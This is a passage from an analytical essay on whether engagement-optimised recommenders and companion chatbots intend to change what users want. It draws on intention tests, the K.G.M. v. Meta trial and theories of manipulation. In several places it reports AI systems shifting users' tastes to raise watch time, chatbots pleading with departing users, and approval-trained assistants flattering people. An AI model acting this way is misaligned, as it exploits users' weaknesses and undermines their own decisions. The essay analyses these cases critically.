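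The second half of the last condition is very broad, but Ashton thinks it reflects what courts do when they cannot directly observe what a defendant was thinking. A person can intend a result even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit still intended to kill. The law also recognises oblique intent, which covers side effects the person knew were almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths.

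The third condition is the hardest for a recommender to meet, because it may have no estimate of what its choices do to people. A system trained by model-free reinforcement learning learns which actions tend to be rewarded without learning to predict their consequences. Ashton accepts that such a system might not explicitly predict any outcome, but argues that it plans implicitly, since later rewards raise the value it assigns to earlier steps.

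Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention causally in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that it maximises expected utility given its beliefs.

Whether a recommender intends a change can depend on how finely the analyst divides the world into variables. Suppose that pranks make a user like pranks more and documentaries less, and that the recommender gains only from the first change. The recommender does not intend the loss of interest in documentaries if the analyst models the two changes as separate variables, but it does if a single variable, "taste", covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley problem, and accept that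 people may disagree about the right model.

Carroll and colleagues propose that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about some objective. Their definition does not specify what such an understanding requires, but they suggest that one sign of planning is that the system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person.

### If the outcome were guaranteed anyway

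*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns a similar idea into a test for intention. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

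In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy a system follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ its score. The system intends an outcome $O$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{O_\pi}]$$

where $U_{O_\pi}$ is the score when $O$ is fixed at whatever value $\pi$ would have given it. In other words, once the outcome is guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good.

Suppose that the video service counts watch time over two evenings. Tonight the user would watch a documentary for 30 minutes or prank videos for 20. Showing pranks tonight would strengthen the user's taste for them, and the user would watch 45 minutes of pranks tomorrow. Without that change, the best option tomorrow would be another documentary, which the user would watch for 30 minutes.

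| What happens | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks tonight | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Documentary tonight | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Documentary tonight, stronger taste guaranteed | 30 | 45 | 75 |

A recommender trained on both evenings shows pranks because they bring in 65 minutes of viewing in total, compared with 60 for the documentary. If the user's taste for pranks were guaranteed to grow whatever it showed, the documentary would bring in 75 minutes and the recommender would have no reason to show pranks. It therefore intends the change in taste. If tonight's 20 minutes of viewing were guaranteed instead, the documentary would bring in only 50 minutes and the recommender would still show pranks, so those 20 minutes were not the reason. A myopic recommender, which counts only tonight's viewing, shows the documentary and leaves the user's taste unchanged.

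A second user would watch pranks for 31 minutes tonight but has the same figures for tomorrow as the first user. The myopic recommender shows this user pranks, and the user's taste for them grows. Guaranteeing that growth would not change tonight's figures, 31 minutes against 30, so the recommender would still show pranks. The change in taste is therefore a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

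The long-run recommender also shows this user pranks, and the extra minute tonight and the stronger taste tomorrow are each a sufficient reason to do so. If only the stronger taste were guaranteed, pranks would still win by 76 minutes to 75. If only tonight's 31 minutes were guaranteed, they would win by 76 to 61. If both were guaranteed, the two plans would tie. The full definition handles such cases by guaranteeing several outcomes together, provided that none is superfluous, so it counts the change in taste as intended. The two recommenders show this user the same videos tonight, with the same effect on taste, but only the long-run one intends that effect. An auditor who guaranteed one outcome at a time would miss this intention, and Ward and colleagues concede that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

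The test also excludes lucky outcomes. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest score. Ward and colleagues point out that, under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome, the recommender would intend the user to watch only in this case, because it is the best one possible. The opposite is true under the guarantee test, because the recommender cannot put anyone to sleep.

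Ward and colleagues also prove that a system can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. An auditor applying the incentive criterion looks for the same kind of path. So on this definition, a system that maximises its training score cannot intend to change users unless it also has an incentive to change them.

### A table of scores with no model of the user

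The calculation so far relies on what the system believes about causes and effects. Because a trained model's beliefs are hard to read, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which a system intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the system would respond optimally to any change in the world and changes its behaviour only when doing so raises its score. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the definition as "behavioral rather than mentalistic".

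The long-run recommender could be just a table of numbers learned by Q-learning. For the first user, the table has a value of 65 for pranks and 60 for the documentary, so the recommender picks pranks. The table has no entry for taste and no forecast of tomorrow. If the company retrained the recommender in a world where the user's taste was going to grow anyway, the documentary's value would rise to 75 and the recommender would switch to it. The recommender intended the change in taste by the behavioural definition, but not by a definition that requires an explicit forecast.

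However, the table changed because it was retrained. The distorting two-target predictor has the same problem. If the randomness that its distortion removes were guaranteed to disappear anyway, honest prediction would have the lower loss, so retraining would make it honest. Without retraining, it would go on distorting, because it consists of two fixed numbers. The predictor and its training together therefore pass the behavioural test for intention, but the finished predictor alone does not.

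A trained system can also fail to aim at what its training rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of one of these agents, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so by the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin. A recommender trained on long-run watch time might likewise have learned to show pranks early in every session, even to people whose taste for them could not grow. Researchers could run the same test on the polarising recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans. They would start its simulated users with their clicking already at the 75% maximum and check whether it still spent a quarter of the session showing them articles from the other side.

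The table gives my reading of how the definitions apply to three kinds of recommender.

| Definition | Myopic | Long-run, score table only | Long-run, plans with a model of users' tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton, if the forecast must be explicit | No | No | Yes |
| Ashton, if implicit planning is enough | No | Probably | Yes |
| Carroll and colleagues | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Ward and colleagues, from beliefs | No | Only if we attribute beliefs to it | Yes |
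| Ward and colleagues, from behaviour | No | Yes, if retraining counts | Yes |

An intent test fairly reliably clears the myopic recommender of intending to change what users want, but it clears the long-run one only if intention requires a goal that the system itself encodes and uses in choosing what to do.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, computes an "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The quotient measures how close a policy comes to achieving or avoiding a given goal. It is useful for trained agents with no explicit goals, but it can mislead on its own. The myopic recommender strengthens the second user's taste for pranks as surely as the long-run one does, so it could also score highly.

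### Signs of a represented aim

A learned model of how users change would be one sign that the system has an intention of its own. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that others can recover this model from its choices. For example, one could ask such an agent to choose between two goals: that a prank strengthens the user's taste for pranks in at most $k$ of $n$ showings, or that it does so in more than $k$. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of $k$ at which it switches indicates how likely a prank is to strengthen the taste.

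If the true probability is $p$, the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about 0.11. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything, which matters here because nobody can observe a user's tastes directly. It also shows that the result holds for agents that can pursue fewer kinds of goal.

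These theorems cover agents that pursue different goals on request, so they apply better to a general-purpose assistant than to a recommender with one fixed objective. They show only that the model exists, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not use it for planning. They also prove that an optimal myopic agent need not have such a model. A myopic recommender could therefore lack even oblique intent, since it may be unable to foresee its side effects.

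Researchers can also look for aims in a model's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model with 20 billion parameters navigate a grid. They could decode a rough map and a plan several steps long from its activations, and its moves were broadly consistent with both. Its behaviour alone was harder to interpret. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. An observer might have concluded that the model wanted keys. A companion app that pleads with users when they say goodbye could be misleading in the same way, if its model pleads only because characters in its training text do.

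In an assistant, researchers could similarly look for an internal feature that tracks how susceptible a user is. Finding one would not be enough to show intention, since the feature might track only a cue, like the favourite colour that the approval-trained chatbot used. The evidence would be stronger if editing the feature to indicate a resistant user made the manipulation stop, and stronger still if the model also forecast the effect of its reply and used the forecast. Researchers already run similar experiments on models that play board games, by changing the model's internal representation of the board and checking whether its next move changes to match.

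A model's failure to influence users does not show that it has no aim to do so, since an assistant that cannot keep people talking may only lack the skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability by measuring a model's skills on subtasks and then checking how fully it uses them on the whole task.

Written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". The reasoning is believable because it matches the change in the model's behaviour, although the researchers had supplied the goal and asked for the reasoning.

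A chatbot's written reasons are less reliable when its aim comes from training, as with the motivated reasoning of approval-trained chatbots. A plan can also exist before any text describes it. In the grid experiment, the model's activations held longer plans before it wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when they focused on the next move. Reasoning that never mentions influencing the user is therefore only weak evidence that a chatbot has no such aim, while an explicit mention is better evidence that it does, especially if the chatbot acts differently once the effect is guaranteed.

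It is hard to guarantee an effect in conversation without changing something else. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The behavioural test, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a companion app "I'll be back tomorrow anyway" would have a similar flaw, because it guarantees the user's return but also makes the goodbye warmer.

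### Optimisation or intention

The behavioural definition seems to give thermostats intentions, since a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold and would leave it off if the room were going to be warm anyway. Ward and colleagues admit that the definition covers "a very broad range of systems". One objection is that it describes optimisation and calls it intention. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, our recommender's behaviour might equally fit the goal of strengthening the user's taste for pranks or the goal of lengthening tomorrow's session. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) adds that the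 intention realised in a trained system consists of layers of human intention rather than one the machine formed.

Ashton replies that intention does not need a human mind. Crows bend wire into hooks to reach food, and courts convict corporations of crimes that require intent. Courts also infer intent from conduct because, as one English judge told a jury, they cannot take the top off a man's head and look inside. These points show that something other than a human could have intentions, but not that every optimiser does.

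I think a better reply is that the test helps predict what a system will do when someone blocks its current behavior. Suppose the company stops its recommender from showing pranks in the evening. For the second user, the myopic recommender switches to documentaries, and the taste for pranks stops growing. The long-run recommender, once retrained, would look for another way to strengthen that taste, such as showing pranks at lunchtime. This difference matters to anyone trying to prevent the change, whether or not they call it intention. An ordinary thermostat has only one way to warm a room, so attributing an intention to it would not help us predict its behavior any better.

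## Whether the developer's choice of objective supplies the missing intention

Whether a recommender has intentions would matter less if its developer intended to change what users want. Someone at the company chose to maximise watch time, approval or return visits, and may have known how that would affect users. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury had to decide a similar question about Meta and Google in a lawsuit over a young woman's compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube.

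### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, Kaley G.M., was 20 at the time of the verdict. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and said she was on social media "all day long" as a child. She had also sued the owners of TikTok and Snapchat, who settled before the trial.

Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* explains that they also blamed recommendation systems that keep selecting material to hold a user's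 attention. The court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

The jury saw internal documents about engagement. YouTube once had a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of raising watch time above a billion hours a day by the end of 2016. According to one Meta document, the company had to attract children as tweens to "win big with teens". Another Meta memo found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. These documents show the companies' business goals, but not which scores engineers used to train the ranking models. A company with a watch-time goal is, however, more likely to train on watch time.

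Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company does not design its platforms to maximise time spent and focuses on giving users value. He also asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they were not having a good experience. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports Kaley's testimony that some of her experiences online made her feel bad, but being away from social media made her feel worse, so she felt compelled to keep scrolling. On her account, her continued use was poor evidence that she was having a good experience.

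The companies mainly disputed causation, pointing to evidence of abuse and conflict at home and to the lack of an addiction diagnosis in her medical records. YouTube's data showed that she watched its short videos for only about a minute a day on average. Google's lawyer argued that users ultimately control how they use their devices, and Meta's lawyer argued that the company was not intentionally trying to harm anyone.

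*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. The jury also found that the companies knew the platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors and failed to warn of this adequately. Kaley had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not that the platforms were the only cause. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages, 70% from Meta and 30% from Google. It then found that the companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way. Nine votes were enough for a verdict, and the jury voted 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on damages and their division.

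### Malice without a wish to harm

California's Civil Code allows punitive damages if a plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one for ordinary damages. Malice can mean conduct intended to injure the plaintiff, or "despicable" conduct with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Conscious disregard requires that the defendant know dangerous consequences are probable and deliberately fail to avoid them. The California Supreme Court has held that a drunk driver can act with conscious disregard without wanting to hit anyone.

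The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, relied on conscious disregard when she upheld the punitive damages in June. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement from lawyers on Kaley's side, quotes her finding that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users". It also quotes her as finding substantial evidence that YouTube had put its profits ahead of minors' safety. Meta therefore could not defeat the finding of malice just by arguing that it was not trying to harm users.

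The verdict also does not establish that either company wanted its users to become addicted. Some news reports said the jury had found that the companies deliberately built addictive apps. But Kuhl, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, said YouTube used features that "would maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". This describes the features' effect and is compatible with the company wanting only engagement.

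### Appeals and later cases

Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists possible grounds for appeal, including Section 230, free speech, the difficulty of proving causation in someone with earlier trauma, and the fact that product liability law developed around physical goods. An appeals court could overturn the verdict on any of these grounds without considering what the companies intended.

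No other Los Angeles plaintiff has taken a case to a verdict. A Florida minor known as R.K.C. dropped his claims against Meta in July without payment, after settling with the other companies. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports that Meta had argued he averaged only 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram. In the autumn, Meta settled during jury selection for the next trial. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on November 2.

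A larger case brought by the states also ended without a verdict when Meta agreed in August to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps for users under 18. The changes include a default limit of two hours a day and the option of a non-personalised feed (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The states had accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use, but the settlement did not resolve whether Meta had intended such use.

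### The argument for transfer

A developer's intention could stand in for the one that the system seems to lack. The argument goes like this:

1. The company wants a number, such as watch time over six months, to go up.
2. Changing what users want is an effective way to raise it.
3. The company knows this.
4. The company trains a system to find whatever raises the number, and does not rule out changing users.
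5. The company therefore intends to change what users want, or at least accepts it as a means.

The first four steps are factual, and a company can dispute any of them. Zuckerberg in effect disputed step 1 when he denied that Meta designs for time spent. The last step depends on the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain but does not intend it, since the treatment would work just as well if it were painless, whereas a torturer who does the same intends the pain because the plan depends on it.

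A company can compare itself to the dentist because it aims to increase time spent, not to change what users want. This reply works for some effects of a feed. If people lose sleep because they watch late at night, the lost sleep doesn't add to their viewing time. The reply works less well for a stronger taste for pranks, because that taste is part of how the hypothetical video service gets its extra minutes.

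A company that trains a recommender on long-run watch time, knowing that changing users' tastes is what works, is in a similar position to a landlord who offers an agent a bonus for every tenant gone by June, knowing that the agent usually frightens tenants into leaving. The landlord never mentions fear and might prefer not to hear about it, but has asked for whatever works and knows what that is likely to be. The comparison holds even if the company's method emerged in training and the company never chose it. It is much weaker if the company knows only that changing tastes is one possibility among many.

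### Two companies with the same score

Ward and colleagues test AI systems for intention by considering whether an agent would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The same test can be applied to a company. In the earlier two-evening example, a recommender scored on one evening at a time gets 60 minutes of viewing, while one scored on both evenings gets 65 by strengthening the user's taste for pranks.

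Suppose company A chooses the two-evening score to get those five extra minutes. If the user's taste for pranks were going to grow anyway, both recommenders would show a documentary tonight and pranks tomorrow, for 75 minutes. Company A would then have no reason to prefer the two-evening score, so it intends the change in taste.

Company B chooses the same score because its viewers complain about clickbait, which increases viewing time at first but later loses goodwill. It also expects tastes to change, but it would choose the score even if tastes could not change. The change in taste is a side effect for company B, provided that the extra five minutes of viewing play no part in its decision. A company that sells adverts by the minute would find that hard to show. If it also wanted those minutes, and either reason alone would have been enough, the full version of the test would count the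 change as intended.

The two companies could end up with identical recommenders, so an auditor could not tell the companies apart by studying the code. The evidence would have to come from emails, launch reviews and testimony about why staff chose the score.

### Near certainty about a crowd

Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that, under American tort law, a defendant can intend a harm without desiring it if they know with "substantial certainty" that it will happen. The standard example is *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 case about a five-year-old boy who moved a chair just before a woman sat down. He could be liable for battery if he knew she was about to sit, even if he did not want her to fall.

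This rule is hard to apply to a service with millions of users. Suppose a feed has a 2% chance of giving any one user a strong new craving, and ten million people use it. The company can be practically certain that about 200,000 people will develop the craving, even though each user is unlikely to. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, would limit the rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small, localised group, so the company could lack legal intent towards any of them. Without that limit, a carmaker would intend every death that it could predict from accident statistics.

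### Too little concern for the person

The philosopher Marcia Baron suggests a way to avoid the problem of means and side effects. In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), she argues that people can manipulate someone without intending to manipulate, if they intend to get that person to do something and are reckless about how they do it, showing too little concern for the person as an agent.

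Suppose a father wants his daughter to run the family shop and keeps mentioning his weak heart. He might sincerely deny manipulating her, since he is thinking only that she should stay. On Baron's account, he can still have a manipulator's state of mind, because he wants her to stay and does not much care whether she decides by weighing her reasons or by giving in to guilt.

A company can have this state of mind without aiming to change what anyone wants. It intends people to keep watching or to come back tomorrow. If it does not care whether they do so because the service is good or because the feed exploits a weakness, it meets both of Baron's conditions. Assuming the influence itself is manipulative, the company would then be the manipulator and the recommender its tool, and it would not matter whether the recommender has intentions.

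Baron's account resembles California's rule on conscious disregard, since neither requires a wish to harm. But the California rule concerns people's rights and safety, whereas Baron's account concerns how someone treats another person's ability to decide. A feed could bypass that ability without endangering anyone.

Nearly every business intends people to do something, just as a novelist who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger wants readers to turn the page. Whether a case qualifies therefore depends almost entirely on "too little concern", which is a matter of degree. A company that asks users whether they regret their viewing, and drops a ranking change that raises both viewing and regret, shows more concern than one that records only viewing time.

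A company can intend to influence each of its users even if it knows them only as an average, which weakens the objection that Baron has one person influencing another in mind. A con artist who sends the same letter to 10,000 strangers intends each reader to reply, and a recommender goes further by adjusting its message to each person.

### Three legal theories

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) reject the search for a machine's intention in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They write that the law can either ascribe intentions to entities that lack them or hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Under a reasonableness standard, the question for the video service is whether a careful company would have trained on six months of watch time without checking what happened to its users' tastes. The negligence findings against Meta and Google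 rested on a standard of this kind.

A reasonableness standard is easier to apply than a test of intention, but it supports only a finding of negligence, even against a company that planned to change its users. Anyone who thinks manipulation is a distinctive wrong will want to separate that company from one that should have been more careful.

The legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a corporation shows its state of mind through the policies, practices and systems of conduct that it adopts and operates. Under this theory, which she calls systems intentionality, nobody needs to find a guilty employee. If the video service trains on long-run watch time, releases whichever version keeps the most users, and has no procedure for stopping a version that harms them, these practices together are evidence that the company means to keep users by whatever method works.

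Bant's approach is risky because a system can do something nobody wanted. During the "sleep reminder" campaign on a Chinese video platform, reminders to go to bed increased late-night viewing. Anyone who inferred the platform's intention from that result would conclude the opposite of what it intended. The inference is safer when a company has seen a system's results and kept it running.

Gervais and Nay go further towards treating AI conduct as intentional, but they too put the responsibility on people, and would attribute an AI system's conduct to the humans or companies behind it. They treat legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not as a description of a mental state. Contract law, for instance, lets automated systems make binding agreements that no human reviews, because the decision to deploy the system supplies the intent. They add that if a manufacturer deliberately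 designs a product to induce a certain kind of reliance, this choice can substitute for proof that it meant to harm anyone.

They also report an experiment on whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention. They asked an agent to build a small web server and sabotaged its work with missing files, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, and it rarely just repeated a failed command. This is good evidence that an agent can pursue an assigned goal persistently, but weaker evidence about recommenders and companion apps, because nobody assigned them the goal of changing the user.

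The table shows whether companies with different states of mind would be responsible, under each of these accounts, for changing their users.

| Account | Company planned on the change | Company foresaw it and did not care | Company never suspected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict intention | Yes | No | No |
| Substantial certainty | Yes | Only if nearly certain, and perhaps only for identifiable people | No |
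| Baron | Yes | Yes, if the influence is manipulative | Only if its ignorance shows too little concern |
| California malice | If it meant to injure users or knew they were in danger | If it knew they were in danger | No |
| Reasonable care | If users came to harm | If a careful company would have acted | If a careful company would have known |
| Bant | Yes | Usually, if it kept the system running | Not at first |

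Most of the disagreement is about the company that foresaw the change and did not care, which may well be the commonest kind.

### Accuracy, approval and retention

How well the argument for transfer works also depends on the objective. One way to judge this is to ask whether the company would still count a higher score as a success if it knew how the system achieved it.

Choosing predictive accuracy as the objective usually doesn't mean that the developer intends to change what users want. A news service, for example, trains its recommender to predict clicks because it wants to know what readers like. If the recommender becomes more accurate by narrowing readers' interests, the service is no better at discovering the tastes they already had. The change in readers is then closer to a measurement error than to a means to the company's end. This could be different if the company knew that predictable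 readers were also worth more to advertisers.

Choosing user approval as the objective supplies the intention in some cases but not others. A company that trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings may want helpful answers and regard flattery as a failure, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. But people who enjoy flattery may also come back more often, and a company that values those visits benefits from the failure. Its intention then depends on what it does when the answers users approve of are not the helpful ones.

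The argument works best for retention, since return visits are what the company wants. A user who returns out of craving counts as much as one who returns because the service is useful. The 11-year-olds in Meta's memo were valuable to the company whatever their reason for coming back. But training on retention does not prove that the company intends to change anyone, since it could try to bring users back by improving the service, as a restaurant can by cooking well. The argument also requires that the company know that changed wants account for a substantial part of its retention, or be indifferent to whether they do.

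### What a company learns after launch

When a company chooses an objective, it may know very little about its effects, but it may know a great deal a year later. The platform behind the sleep campaign had no reason to expect that bedtime reminders would keep people up. If it saw the results and then ran the same campaign again to increase viewing, it would intend the extra viewing and would be using the reminders as a means, even if the videos and the recommender were unchanged.

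Later knowledge bears on the decisions that follow it, though it does not make the original launch intentional. Companies make many such decisions about engagement-optimised systems, because they keep retraining them and choosing between versions. Each time, staff can change the score, add a safeguard, warn users or leave the system as it is. The companies behind the five companion apps in the audit of goodbyes can no longer easily claim that nobody knew their chatbots plead with users who try to leave. If the companies keep those replies because they make conversations last longer, the replies have become a means to that end, even if they began as an accident.

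A rule that depends on knowledge gives companies a reason not to study whether their feeds change people's tastes. Few platforms seem eager to publish such studies, and a company that never runs one can more easily deny having known. Courts address this problem with the doctrine of willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. That would cover an executive who cancels a study for fear of the result, but not a company that never thought of the question. A reasonableness standard covers both, which is one of its main advantages over a test of intention.

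### Where transfer fails

Nobody could have been expected to foresee some of the changes in users. In experiments by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, population-based training taught learners to change their own future inputs, although developers use that method only to find good settings. An engineer who used it before anyone had described this effect would neither have intended the effect nor been careless about it. Now that the effect has been published, engineers have less of an excuse for not foreseeing it.

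The argument is also weak when a company has tried to remove the incentive. Myopic recommenders changed simulated users' tastes without being rewarded for it. A company that chose a myopic score to avoid influencing its users has not accepted influence as a means. If the company later learns that tastes are shifting anyway, doing nothing may be negligent, but its choice of objective is still weak evidence that it planned the shift.

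Behaviour that a model imitates does not come from the developer's choice of objective. If a companion chatbot begs users to stay only because it is copying dialogue from novels, no training score rewarded it for delaying them. The company is still responsible for other choices, such as selling the chatbot as a devoted partner or ignoring complaints about its farewells. Those choices may show too little concern for users, and any case for blame has to start from them rather than from the training score.

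Finally, several parties may make the relevant choices. One company trains a language model, another turns it into a companion app, and a user writes a jealous character that threatens to harm itself when its partner leaves. The first company may know that its model can sound possessive, the second may know that long conversations bring in money, and the user may know that jealousy makes a good story. Possibly none of them intended what happens to the person who falls in love with the character. The Los Angeles jury had an easier task, since Meta and Google had each designed and run their own platforms.

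The same problem arises inside a single company. A data scientist may know that a ranking change gives some teenagers a craving, while the executive who approves the change knows only that retention has risen. Gervais and Nay note that courts sometimes add together what different employees know and attribute the total to the corporation. California's rule on punitive damages is stricter, because it requires an officer, director or managing agent to have shown the conscious disregard or approved it. If the data scientist's finding never reaches anyone that senior, the company can escape punitive damages even though its employees together had all the relevant knowledge.

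## Whether unintended preference shifts are manipulation

If a recommender changes what users want, but neither the system nor its developer intended the change, many philosophers would say that the users weren't manipulated, because manipulation has to be intentional. But some accounts require less than a conscious intention, and a few require no intention at all.

### Accounts that need no conscious plan

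The philosopher Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for those states, in ways that are typically or probably against that person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups this with accounts of manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle, who proposed an earlier version, spelled out some of the ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something that matters less for the choice.

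Barnhill's definition does not mention intention. But philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard determines whether a belief or desire is faulty. Some think the manipulator must regard it as faulty, which rules out manipulation by a recommender with no opinion about pranks. Others think it only has to be faulty, and a recommender could produce a faulty desire without having any view of it. Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

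Desires are also harder to fault than beliefs. A user of the hypothetical video service who comes to prefer pranks, and enjoys them, has not made an obvious mistake. The month-long chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues provides a better candidate for a faulty desire, since some participants came to want the model more while liking it less. It is hard to see how a desire that grows as enjoyment shrinks serves the person who has it.

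Allen Wood allows for manipulation without a manipulator. On a view like this, a market or a feed could manipulate people even if nobody planned it. Wood also wants the word to describe objective facts about a situation, so that calling something manipulation can give a reason to condemn it, not just express disapproval.

On Kate Manne's account, manipulation requires a motive, but the manipulator need not be aware of it. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan does not consciously intend this, but it seems fair to call her manipulative. A recommender presumably has no hidden motives. The example better fits a company's staff, who might sincerely believe that they are building something people love while acting on a wish to keep users scrolling.

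For the philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, manipulation is careless influence. Someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if they

1. aim to get that person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregard whether the method reveals to the person whatever reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

A father who feeds a toddler by pretending the spoon is an aeroplane meets both conditions. He cares whether the child has a reason to eat, but he did not choose the game to reveal that reason. Klenk accepts such results because he treats manipulation as morally neutral and suspects that parents may often manipulate young children.

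Klenk's definition still requires an aim, though not a conscious one. For machines, he suggests replacing the aim with a function. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) argues that YouTube's recommender "wants" people to stay only in a metaphorical sense, but that its influence on them is not accidental, because it optimises for engagement. Klenk adds in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the goal of revealing reasons does not explain what the recommender offers, even when it offers an extremist video.

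Klenk's account is broad enough that it can apply to a recommender trained on watch time even when it offers an excellent documentary, since the recommender is still indifferent to the viewer's reasons. The account fits what people watch tonight better than it fits changes in their taste. A myopic recommender's function is to get people to watch now, and its recommendations may be manipulative on this account, but it has no function of changing what anyone likes. Klenk treats whether someone has been manipulated as a separate question. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, so to say that the service had manipulated a user into watching pranks, we would have to identify the injustice.

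### Hidden influence and open guilt trips

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat intention as central to manipulation, which they define as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. People who later find out feel played, because they realise they did not understand their own motives at the time.

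Part of the definition describes a feed well, since a recommender adapts to each person's weaknesses without anyone listing them. But the definition also requires intention, so an unintended change in taste is not manipulation, however well hidden it is.

The covertness requirement also has problems, since plenty of manipulation seems to be open. Klenk borrows an example from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend saying things like "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" Janice feels so guilty that she cancels, although she may know what he is doing.

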